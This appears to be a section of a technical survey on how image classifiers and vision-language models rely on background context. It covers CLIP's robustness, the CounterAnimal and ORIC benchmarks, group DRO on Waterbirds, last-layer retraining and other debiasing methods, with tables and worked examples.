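Recht and colleagues fitted a line that puts a classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet at about 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that starts at 75% and loses only 6 points scores 69%, so its effective robustness, the gap above the line, is about 6 points.

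These gains are weak evidence about whether the models rely less on context. ImageNetV2 keeps objects in their usual surroundings. On ObjectNet, a model that is better at recognizing upside-down chairs would rise above the line even if it relied on the background as much as before.

### Is it the language or the pictures?

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training images, its use of text and its loss, so any of these could explain the improvement. Fang and colleagues tested them separately. They retrieved the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained CLIP-style networks on the images with this text, and classifiers on the same images with class labels. On most of the changed test sets, both kinds of network had roughly the same accuracy for a given accuracy on ImageNet, so learning from text made no difference to robustness.

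In their second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million images from YFCC, a dataset on which CLIP training raises effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, by having it match altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and texts scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

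The other candidate explanations did not account for CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred trials, changing the wording of the class descriptions raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy. Contrastive training on ImageNet's own images gave little or no robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on more images of the same kind moves a model along the line but not above it. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's more diverse training images explain almost all of its robustness, and that text helps mainly by making such images easy to collect.

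*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports this conclusion. It reports that effective robustness fell sharply when a linear classifier was trained with ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP's fixed image network. The network's features had not changed, so training on ImageNet images must have led the classifier to combine those features in a less robust way.

The experiments are not conclusive. The networks trained on ImageNet's Flickr text reached at most 31.5% on ImageNet, far below OpenAI's models, and text might matter more at higher accuracy. Text also supplied the class labels in the YFCC experiment. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues also did not identify which property of the more diverse images helps.

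CLIP's robustness may come from having seen training images very similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, then retraining the model. Accuracy hardly fell, so similarity alone can't explain the robustness.

### CounterAnimal

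If robustness depends on the training images, a model trained on web data may have avoided ImageNet's spurious cues but learned others, which tests designed around ImageNet could miss. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so its images reflect that network's weaknesses. This problem affects ObjectNet less because its backgrounds are random, but it shows household objects, so it can't be used to test whether a model associates polar bears with snow.

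Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal by finding backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and removed those in which the animal was unclear, mostly hidden or small. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph and had one CLIP model classify the photographs by choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

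| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9 | Hand | 17.0 |

These photographs need no cutting and pasting, but the animal's pose can change along with the background. A vulture spreads its wings in the sky and usually folds them in a tree, so part of the 46-point drop for vultures could come from the pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) similarly argues that reliance on the background can't fully explain the gap between the two groups for the models it tests.

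The model that Wang and colleagues used to select the photographs scored 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard one, a drop of 30 points. This overstates the effect, because they chose the groups for which that model's scores differed most. Two models with the same architecture but different training data dropped by about 24 points, so selection by a single model can't account for most of the gap.

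### Are CLIP models worse than ImageNet classifiers?

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy dropped by 8 to 20 points, compared with 9 to 30 for the 21 CLIP models. They conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these backgrounds. However, models with higher accuracy tend to lose fewer points, so it is fairer to compare models that do about equally well on the easy photographs. The table shows five such pairs. In the transformers' names, the letter gives the size (B is smaller than L) and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

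| CLIP model and its training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | ImageNet network | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 |

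On the hard photographs, the CLIP models score between half a point higher and 7 points lower than their ImageNet counterparts. CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet is therefore absent here.

This doesn't establish that ImageNet networks rely less on the background in general. CounterAnimal uses backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, and a test built from the failures of an ImageNet network might favour CLIP. The ImageNet networks had also trained on labelled photographs of all 45 animals. *From What to How* (2025) points the other way, finding CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing in the image.

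Larger CLIP models lose fewer accuracy points on CounterAnimal. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. On the probit scale, which accounts for the larger model's higher accuracy, the drop shrinks only from 0.54 to 0.42. More training data brings no consistent improvement. ViT-L/14 loses 15.1 points when trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B's 2 billion.

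Wang and colleagues also credit carefully filtered training data, such as DataComp, with greater robustness. Filtering raised accuracy on both groups of photographs. A ViT-B/16 trained on another heavily filtered dataset scored 85.0% and 70.6% on the two groups, almost the same as OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14, which scored 85.4% and 70.3%. Better data seems to have made the smaller model more accurate overall, but no less dependent on the background than other models with similar accuracy.

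### Does learning from captions protect against shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version of CLIP with two classes of object. The object's own feature has a strength of 1 and a standard deviation σ. The background has a strength μ, which is larger if it fills more of the picture, and a standard deviation $\sigma_b$. It matches the object in a share *p* of the training images. If *p* is close to 1 and there are many training images, the error on images with the wrong background is at least about

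$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. With σ at 1, μ at 2 and $\sigma_b$ at 0.5, the fraction is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%, when guessing would give 50%. The result applies to linear networks and to backgrounds strong enough to overpower the object, so it shows that CLIP's loss can lead to a context shortcut but not how often it does.

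Captions might still help if they mention the background, since a model could then connect the word "snow" with the snow and "bear" with the bear. Wang and colleagues tested this on COCO images with coloured backgrounds. Each of nine classes had its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and the colours changed in the test. They trained CLIP further on captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training with class labels did, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness doesn't come from language.

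### Other tests of CLIP

Several tests that don't depend on selecting a CLIP model's failures also show that the background has an effect. One uses Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of land birds on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not trained on this dataset, so it must have learned to associate birds with their surroundings from web data, unless the pasting itself made some birds harder to recognise.

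*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to choose between spiders and crabs, it correctly classified about 42% of spiders pictured on a beach, which is worse than guessing. The paper argues that CLIP has also learned useful features of the animals, but often relies on the background when it classifies images without further training.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes a test that adds noise to background regions known to be spurious for a class. In its examples, the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 fell by 26 to 75 points. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar noise pattern, as in the noise experiments by Moayeri and colleagues. Researchers still use CounterAnimal, for instance in *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for adjusting how a model represents an image.

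### ORIC: objects that don't fit the scene

Many models that answer questions about images combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per photograph. MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% on the easy group and 39.7% on the hard one, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%. Accuracy on the hard group was therefore about a sixth lower for MiniGPT-4 and a quarter lower for LLaVA-1.5.

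*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with questions such as "Is there a train in the image?" In a picture of an office, GPT-5 correctly reported a computer mouse but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that wasn't there.

The benchmark has 1,000 questions about objects that are present and 1,000 about objects that are absent, all based on COCO images. To find present objects that don't fit the scene, Li and colleagues split the labelled objects in each image into a larger half and a smaller half by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the image, and asked whether one of the smaller objects was also there. If GPT-5 answered no, that object became a candidate for a question.

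To find absent objects that would fit, they used CLIP to find the most similar other picture and score how well each absent object's name matched it. They kept the names with the highest scores. They checked 300 questions by hand and found six with a wrong label or a context that wasn't misleading.

They asked 18 models the questions in four wordings and averaged the results. They also tested two detectors that search for objects named in a text. For comparison, the table includes accuracy on POPE, an older benchmark with the same kind of question. Guessing would score 50% on either benchmark.

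| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | ORIC accuracy (%) | Present objects found (%) | Absent objects correctly denied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 88.6 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 86.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 77.0 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.6 | 81.5 | 67.6 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 82.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 85.1 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 55.1 |
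| OWLv2 (detector) | 86.6 | 72.3 | 63.1 | 81.4 |

(The paper gives 88.6% for GPT-5 in the last column, but its other figures for GPT-5 imply 86.6%.)

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 miss more than a quarter of the present objects and report about one in seven of the absent ones. LLaVA-1.6 and Grounding DINO err more often by reporting absent objects. These differences partly reflect each model's tendency to answer yes. For the detectors, Li and colleagues counted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a yes, and a higher threshold would produce more misses and fewer false reports. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question, so its 50% score doesn't measure whether it relies on context.

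ORIC also has more small objects than POPE. GPT-5 finds 78% of small objects, 88% of medium ones and 94% of large ones on POPE, compared with 68%, 72% and 84% on ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, the share of objects GPT-5 finds on it would fall by about 3 percentage points, but the actual difference between the two benchmarks is about 16 points. The mix of these three broad size groups therefore explains only a small part of the difference, although objects in the same group may still differ in size or visibility.

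In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE and changed the object each one asked about, but kept the pictures the same. For example, they asked about a vehicle at a baseball field instead of a bat, or about a sheep in a picture that showed only a cow. Four models, including GPT-5, answered at least 96% of the original questions correctly but only 56 to 60% of the new ones. Li and colleagues attribute the whole drop to context because the images are identical, but the new questions may also be visually harder. A vehicle in the distance is harder to see than a bat in a player's hands, and a cow is easier to mistake for a sheep than for a truck.

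### Errors of seeing and errors of expectation

A model can miss a train pictured in an office because its image encoder did not capture the train, or because its language model assigned a low probability to a train in that setting. Li and colleagues describe both as weak evidence from the object combined with a strong expectation from the scene. The two causes would need different remedies, but the experiments only partly separate them.

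GPT-5 helped choose the benchmark's questions. Given only the names of the other objects, it had answered no for every present object in the benchmark. With the picture, it found 71% of them, so the image usually changed its answer. When Li and colleagues chose present objects at random, GPT-5 found 81.5%. Its score was therefore about 10 points lower on the unexpected objects, but most of its misses could have occurred without any conflict with the scene. Size may explain part of the 10-point gap, since the unexpected objects all came from the smaller half.

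GPT-5 wasn't at an obvious disadvantage, although using it to choose the objects could have made the test unfairly hard for it. Qwen3-VL-8B also lost about 9 points from the same change, and InternVL3-9B lost 12.

The detectors' errors show that a model can report absent objects even without a language model that generates answers. Grounding DINO correctly rejected 85.5% of absent objects when they were chosen at random, but only 53.1% when they were objects that CLIP scored as a good match for a similar scene. GPT-5 fell from 96.1% to 84.5% in the same comparison. The CounterAnimal results for CLIP support the same point, because CLIP compares an image with class names and generates no text. Training on images and text can evidently make a model's visual features depend on context, and a language model added later may inherit that dependence.

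Li and colleagues also sorted errors that three of the models made with all four wordings. They attributed about half to the overall scene and most of the rest to objects that often occur together. But all their categories are kinds of expectation. None covers objects too small or blurred to recognise, so the categories can't show how many errors came from poor vision.

Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step slightly reduced its accuracy, from 79.6% to 78.5%. Further training on 600 questions of the same type, with a reward for correct answers, raised accuracy to 82.9%. After this training, the model correctly reported 89.8% of absent objects as absent, up from 84.7%, but found only 75.9% of present ones, up from 74.6%. That pattern would fit a model that had become more cautious about inferring objects from the scene but not much better at seeing them. Because the training changed the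 whole model, these results can't confirm which part was responsible for the improvement.

In the 2026 test by Guo and colleagues, the models still made many of the same errors after being told that a detector had found, for example, no engines on an aeroplane. If the models had only failed to detect that the part was missing, this information should have corrected more of the errors, unless they had reason to discount the detector's result.

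## What reduces reliance on context, and at what cost?

To make a classifier rely less on context, researchers need some information about which cues to distrust. This information can come from comparing several datasets, from labels for each image's context, or from guesses about those labels. Most methods reduce accuracy somewhat on typical images and raise it more on unusual ones, so their value depends on how common unusual images will be.

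### Training on several datasets

A cue that helps in one dataset but not in others is probably a peculiarity of that dataset. Khosla and colleagues built this idea into the SVM by splitting the weights for dataset *i* into two parts:

$$w_i=w_{vw}+\Delta_i$$

The first part, $w_{vw}$ (for "visual world"), is the same for all datasets, and $\Delta_i$ is the bias of dataset *i*. Training minimises

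$$\frac12\lVert w_{vw}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i,j}\Bigl[C_1\max(0,1-y_{ij}\,w_{vw}\!\cdot x_{ij})+C_2\max(0,1-y_{ij}\,w_i\!\cdot x_{ij})\Bigr]$$

where $x_{ij}$ is image *j* of dataset *i* and $y_{ij}$ is its label. The shared weights have to work on every dataset, while $w_i$ only has to work on its own. SUN09, for example, has many cars on highways under an open sky, so a preference for sky can go into SUN09's $\Delta_i$ instead of the shared weights. A large λ pushes the biases towards zero, which amounts to pooling the datasets.

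Khosla and colleagues trained a model with weights shared across datasets and a separate bias for each dataset. They trained it on three of PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 and tested the shared weights on the fourth. In classification, mAP over five classes was 2.8 points higher than for an SVM trained on the pooled images. In detection, it was 0.7 points higher. The shared weights do worse than a dataset-specific SVM when the test images resemble a known dataset. For cars, their AP averaged 70.9 on the datasets used in training, compared with 74.3 for a separate SVM trained on each. Adding each dataset's bias back raised the average to 74.2.

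The method also can't remove a bias that all the datasets share. If boats are on water in all four, the preference for water goes into the shared weights. Tommasi and colleagues found that pooling the images mostly worked better than this method once neural networks supplied the features.

Pooling has held up well against newer methods too. In *domain generalization*, researchers train a model on images from several sources, called domains, and test it on a source it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image collections, including wildlife pictures from different camera locations. One was plain training, which minimises the average error over the pooled images. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded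 that carefully implemented plain training matched the state of the art on every collection.

Plain training even beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite. On VLCS, which consists of the four datasets that Khosla and colleagues used, it averaged 77.4% on unseen datasets, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier method. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on VLCS, so this comparison partly reflects the difference in networks. The comparison under equal tuning is better evidence against the specialised algorithms. Plain training still doesn't solve the problem, since its accuracy was 97.6% on Caltech-101 but only 63.3% on LabelMe.

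Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute some of the confusion in earlier work to tuning. Researchers need images to choose a method's settings, and images from the unseen domain are by definition unavailable. If researchers use the test domain anyway, they report an accuracy that a user could not have reached.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Labels for each image's context provide more direct information. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset to test methods that use such labels. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests, so that 95% of the training birds had a matching background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups.

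| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land birds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough unusual images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set.

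Plain training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 water birds on land contribute little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)\bigr]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one image, and $P_g$ is the set of images in group *g*. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm gradually adjusts a weight $q_g$ for each group. After drawing an image from group *g*, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where η is a step size, and rescales the four weights to add up to 1. It then changes θ in proportion to $q_g$.

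Suppose all four weights are 0.25, η is 1, and the first image is a water bird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85. The four weights add up to 2.60, so rescaling gives 0.71 for this group and 0.096 for each of the others. The next image is a land bird on land with a loss of 0.1, and its group's weight rises only to 0.105 after rescaling. For gradients of equal size, the first image changes the network nearly seven times as much as the second. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights shift gradually over many images.

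Group DRO works poorly if the network can memorise the training images. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks classified every training image in Waterbirds correctly, so all four groups had a loss near zero and the group weights had little effect. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for plain training. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair in images of celebrity faces, both methods scored 41.1%.

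A much stronger penalty on large weights kept the models from memorising the training data perfectly. Under this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with plain training, which kept the average loss low by fitting the rare birds poorly. Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups are easier to memorise. With *C* at 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

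After a wider search over settings, group DRO was compared with plain training and with a simpler method that draws images from each group equally often.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Equal sampling from the groups | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Equal sampling achieves most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy and loses about half as much average accuracy. But on a language task in the same study, it did worse than plain training on both measures.

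Group DRO's 28-point gain in worst-group accuracy applies to far fewer images than its 3.5-point loss in average accuracy. In 10,000 new images with the same mix of groups as the training set, only about 117 would show water birds on land. If that is the worst group for both methods, group DRO would get 32 more of those images right than plain training, but would make about 350 more errors overall. Its average accuracy would be higher only if water birds on land made up more than about 12% of the images, with the other groups in their original proportions. A user who expects fewer would need another reason to prefer group DRO, such as errors on rare images being especially harmful.

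The labels don't have to be exact. In another test on CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO labels for lipstick and four irrelevant features instead. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with plain training. Knowing only which source an image came from seems to help much less. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included group DRO among the nine algorithms they compared, but its groups were whole domains, which can contain both typical and unusual images.

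### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns its features into class scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally on Waterbirds, then replaced this layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

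Suppose the old last layer adds 2 to the "water bird" score for the bird's features and subtracts 3 for a forest background. A water bird in a forest scores −1, and the network labels it a land bird. The new layer is trained on the balanced set, where the background doesn't predict the label, so it gives the background almost no weight and the score is close to 2. Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding a bird part and a background part closely approximates the network's actual scores on Waterbirds.

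The method can work only if the network has already learned what the birds look like. An experiment tested this by varying how often the backgrounds matched in training and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds match 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
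| Backgrounds match 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Backgrounds always match | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognises the birds almost as well as the other networks when the background is removed. It must have learned the birds' features, but the background overrode them in its predictions.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could distinguish cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the digits. It failed when the digit always matched, although it still succeeded in that case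 if easier pictures, such as coats and dresses, replaced the vehicles. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias can therefore prevent a network from learning the object, but a few exceptions in the training data may be enough to avoid this.

The last layer is also not always the best place to intervene. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

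Retraining only a network's last layer takes little enough compute to be practical for large models. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds. Accuracy on new pictures of that kind improved significantly from a baseline of 86%. When ordinary pictures were mixed into the retraining set, the network lost little accuracy on the original test images, where the background does help.

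### Objects that usually appear together

COCO's labels show which objects appear together in a picture, so researchers can use them as context labels. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) first looked for the classes that depend most on a companion object. For each pair, they divided a classifier's average predicted probability for the object in images with the companion by its average in images without it. If a classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without, the ratio is 4. They selected the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

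One such pair is skis and people. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a reproduction of the study, counted 2,180 training images of skis with a person and 29 without. Singh and colleagues' main method splits the network's final features into two halves. For the 29 images without a person, training adjusts only the first half and sets the second to its recent average, so the first half has to represent the skis themselves. For all other images, training adjusts both halves, and the second can represent context. The method also gives the rare images a greater weight, the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which for skis is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

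The table compares this method with two simpler ones, in the original study and in the reproduction. The scores are mAP over the 20 classes.

| Method | Without companion, original | With companion, original | Without companion, reproduction | With companion, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Removing training images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
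| Ten times the weight on objects without their companion | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Splitting the features | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

Splitting the features isn't the best method for objects without their companions, but it barely lowers performance when the companions are present, while the simpler methods lose at least 5 points. Kim and colleagues confirmed this on COCO. On a dataset of animal attributes, such as spots, they found a slight loss where the original study had found a gain. They also found that the extra weight on rare images is essential, since the split without it scored 23.6, below plain training.

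The gap between 24.5 and 66.2 exaggerates how much the plain classifier depends on companions. The test set has 984 images of skis with a person, 9 of skis without one, and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a classifier ranks 90% of the ski images in each group above all but ten of the images without skis. Precision at that point is 886/896, or 99%, for skis with a person, but 8/18, or 44%, for skis without one. AP would therefore be much lower for the second group even if people made no difference to the classifier. Comparing methods within one column avoids this problem.

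Singh and colleagues also tested the COCO classifiers on UnRel's photographs of unusual situations. Splitting the features raised mAP from 42.0 to 52.1, and Kim and colleagues got an increase from 43.0 to 49.9. Only three of the 20 classes appear in UnRel, so these results are weak evidence about the other 17. Shetty and colleagues also improved results on UnRel by training on pictures with objects erased, but this requires outlines of the objects as well as their names.

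### Guessing the context

Most datasets don't label backgrounds, so several methods train one network in the ordinary way and use it to find images that are probably unusual. A network that relies on water will tend to misclassify water birds on land, so the images it gets wrong may belong to the rare groups. A second network then trains with more weight on those images. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, one such method, Just Train Twice, reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy and 93.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds. It needed no group labels for the training images, but it lost more average accuracy than last-layer retraining and gained less on the worst group.

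The guesses fail if the first network's mistakes have other causes, such as blurred or wrongly labelled pictures, and giving extra weight to wrong labels would do harm. They also fail if the first network makes no mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained networks classified even the rare training birds correctly, so someone using this approach has to stop the first network early or limit it in some other way. Choosing when to stop usually requires the missing labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all of these methods choose their settings using a validation set with group labels, and argue that such labels would be better used to train the model.

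Better guessing also can't remove the need for outside information. If every water bird in a dataset were on water and every land bird on land, nothing in the data would show whether the user wanted to classify birds or backgrounds. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, draws on earlier work to make the general point that nobody can identify which features are shortcuts without some outside information.

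Alavi gets this information from other models. A vision-language model describes the images that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and those it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of descriptions into hypotheses, such as "the background is a forest", and discards any that concern the object itself. The method then edits images to test whether each suspected cue changes the classifier's score, and retrains the classifier on edited images.

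When Alavi supplied the exact edits used to build the benchmarks, the method selected the right ones and beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts. When a model generated the edits instead, the method did not do as well as with exact edits, but it still beat plain training on five of six benchmarks. The second result is closer to what a user could expect, since nobody has a list of the correct edits for an ordinary dataset.

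### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A dataset can have several shortcuts at once. ImageNet, for example, contains watermarked images, and *Mark My Words* (2023) examines their dangers. Alavi credits Li and others (2023) with showing that a remedy for one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, a problem they compared to Whac-A-Mole.

Alavi explains one way this can happen, using a simple linear model that adds up the log-odds of the cues. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the shape had log-odds of 2.20 and the background 2.94. A watermark that matches the animal in 80% of the images would have log-odds of 1.39. A cow on sand with the usual cow watermark then scores 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65, and the classifier correctly labels it a cow. If a remedy stops the classifier from using the watermark, the score falls to −0.74 and the classifier labels it a camel.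 Its weight on the background hasn't changed, but it now makes more errors on unusual backgrounds because the watermark no longer compensates for them.

The result is different for the worst images, in which both cues mislead. Removing the watermark raises their score from −2.13 to −0.74, but the classifier still gets them wrong. Removing the background instead raises the score to 0.81, and the classifier gets every clearly visible animal right even though it still uses the watermark. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, and removing the strongest ones is enough once the object outweighs the rest. A benchmark that varies only one shortcut at a time can therefore make a useful remedy look harmful or fail to reveal a second shortcut.

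Edits can introduce errors of their own. A generated background may cover part of the cow or make it look like a camel while the label stays "cow". In the linear model, if a share *p* of the animals have a clear shape and the log-odds of the remaining shortcuts add up to *R*, the classifier gets all the groups right only if the share of such faulty edits is below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-1/(1+e^{-R})}{2p-1}$$

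With *p* at 0.9, this limit is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8, or 12.5%, if only the watermark is left, and 50% if no shortcuts are left. The limit can be much lower if a shortcut predicts the correct label in every training image. In one such simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. A stronger penalty on large weights restored some tolerance. Alavi's deep networks showed the same patterns, but on images with artificially added cues, so the exact limits may not apply to ordinary photographs.

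### Changing the benchmark

Researchers can evaluate a remedy only if the benchmark contains images with unusual contexts. Benchmark makers have four main ways to provide them.

*Test sets from other sources* follow from the 2011 advice to check every new dataset against existing ones. They can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, such as a copyright tag. Their makers have to match the classes across sources and can't easily separate the effect of context from that of harder pictures. The images also become less informative if researchers tune their models on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who uses test-domain images for tuning say so and limit access to them. In their own study, they allowed each algorithm to be checked against such images only 20 times.

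*Richer negatives*, such as empty harbours, are easy to photograph, but someone has to choose which surroundings to include and check that the object is absent. Testing whether the classifier recognises a boat on a trailer requires more varied positives instead.

Controlled collection removes the correlation between object and background by design, as ObjectNet did with random rooms and viewpoints. It costs more per image because people have to stage each photograph. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds is cheaper and let Sagawa and colleagues set the exact size of each group in Waterbirds, but it reintroduces the problems with edges and lighting. Both approaches also produce an artificial mix of contexts, so the average score doesn't predict accuracy in settings where context is informative.

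Reporting *scores by context* requires no new images if the labels already cover the surroundings, and it shows losses that an average hides. In the reproduction by Kim and colleagues, every method scored between 55.0 and 55.7 mAP over COCO's full set of 171 classes, but their scores on objects without companions differed by more than 5 points.

Finding enough unusual images is difficult. Only 9 of the 993 ski pictures in COCO's test set have no person in them, so one more correct answer on those 9 changes accuracy by 11 points. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 such images. At COCO's rate, a benchmark's makers would have to collect about 28,000 ski pictures to get that many. They could collect far fewer by searching specifically for skis in shops, sheds and hallways, but only if they already suspected that people were the shortcut.
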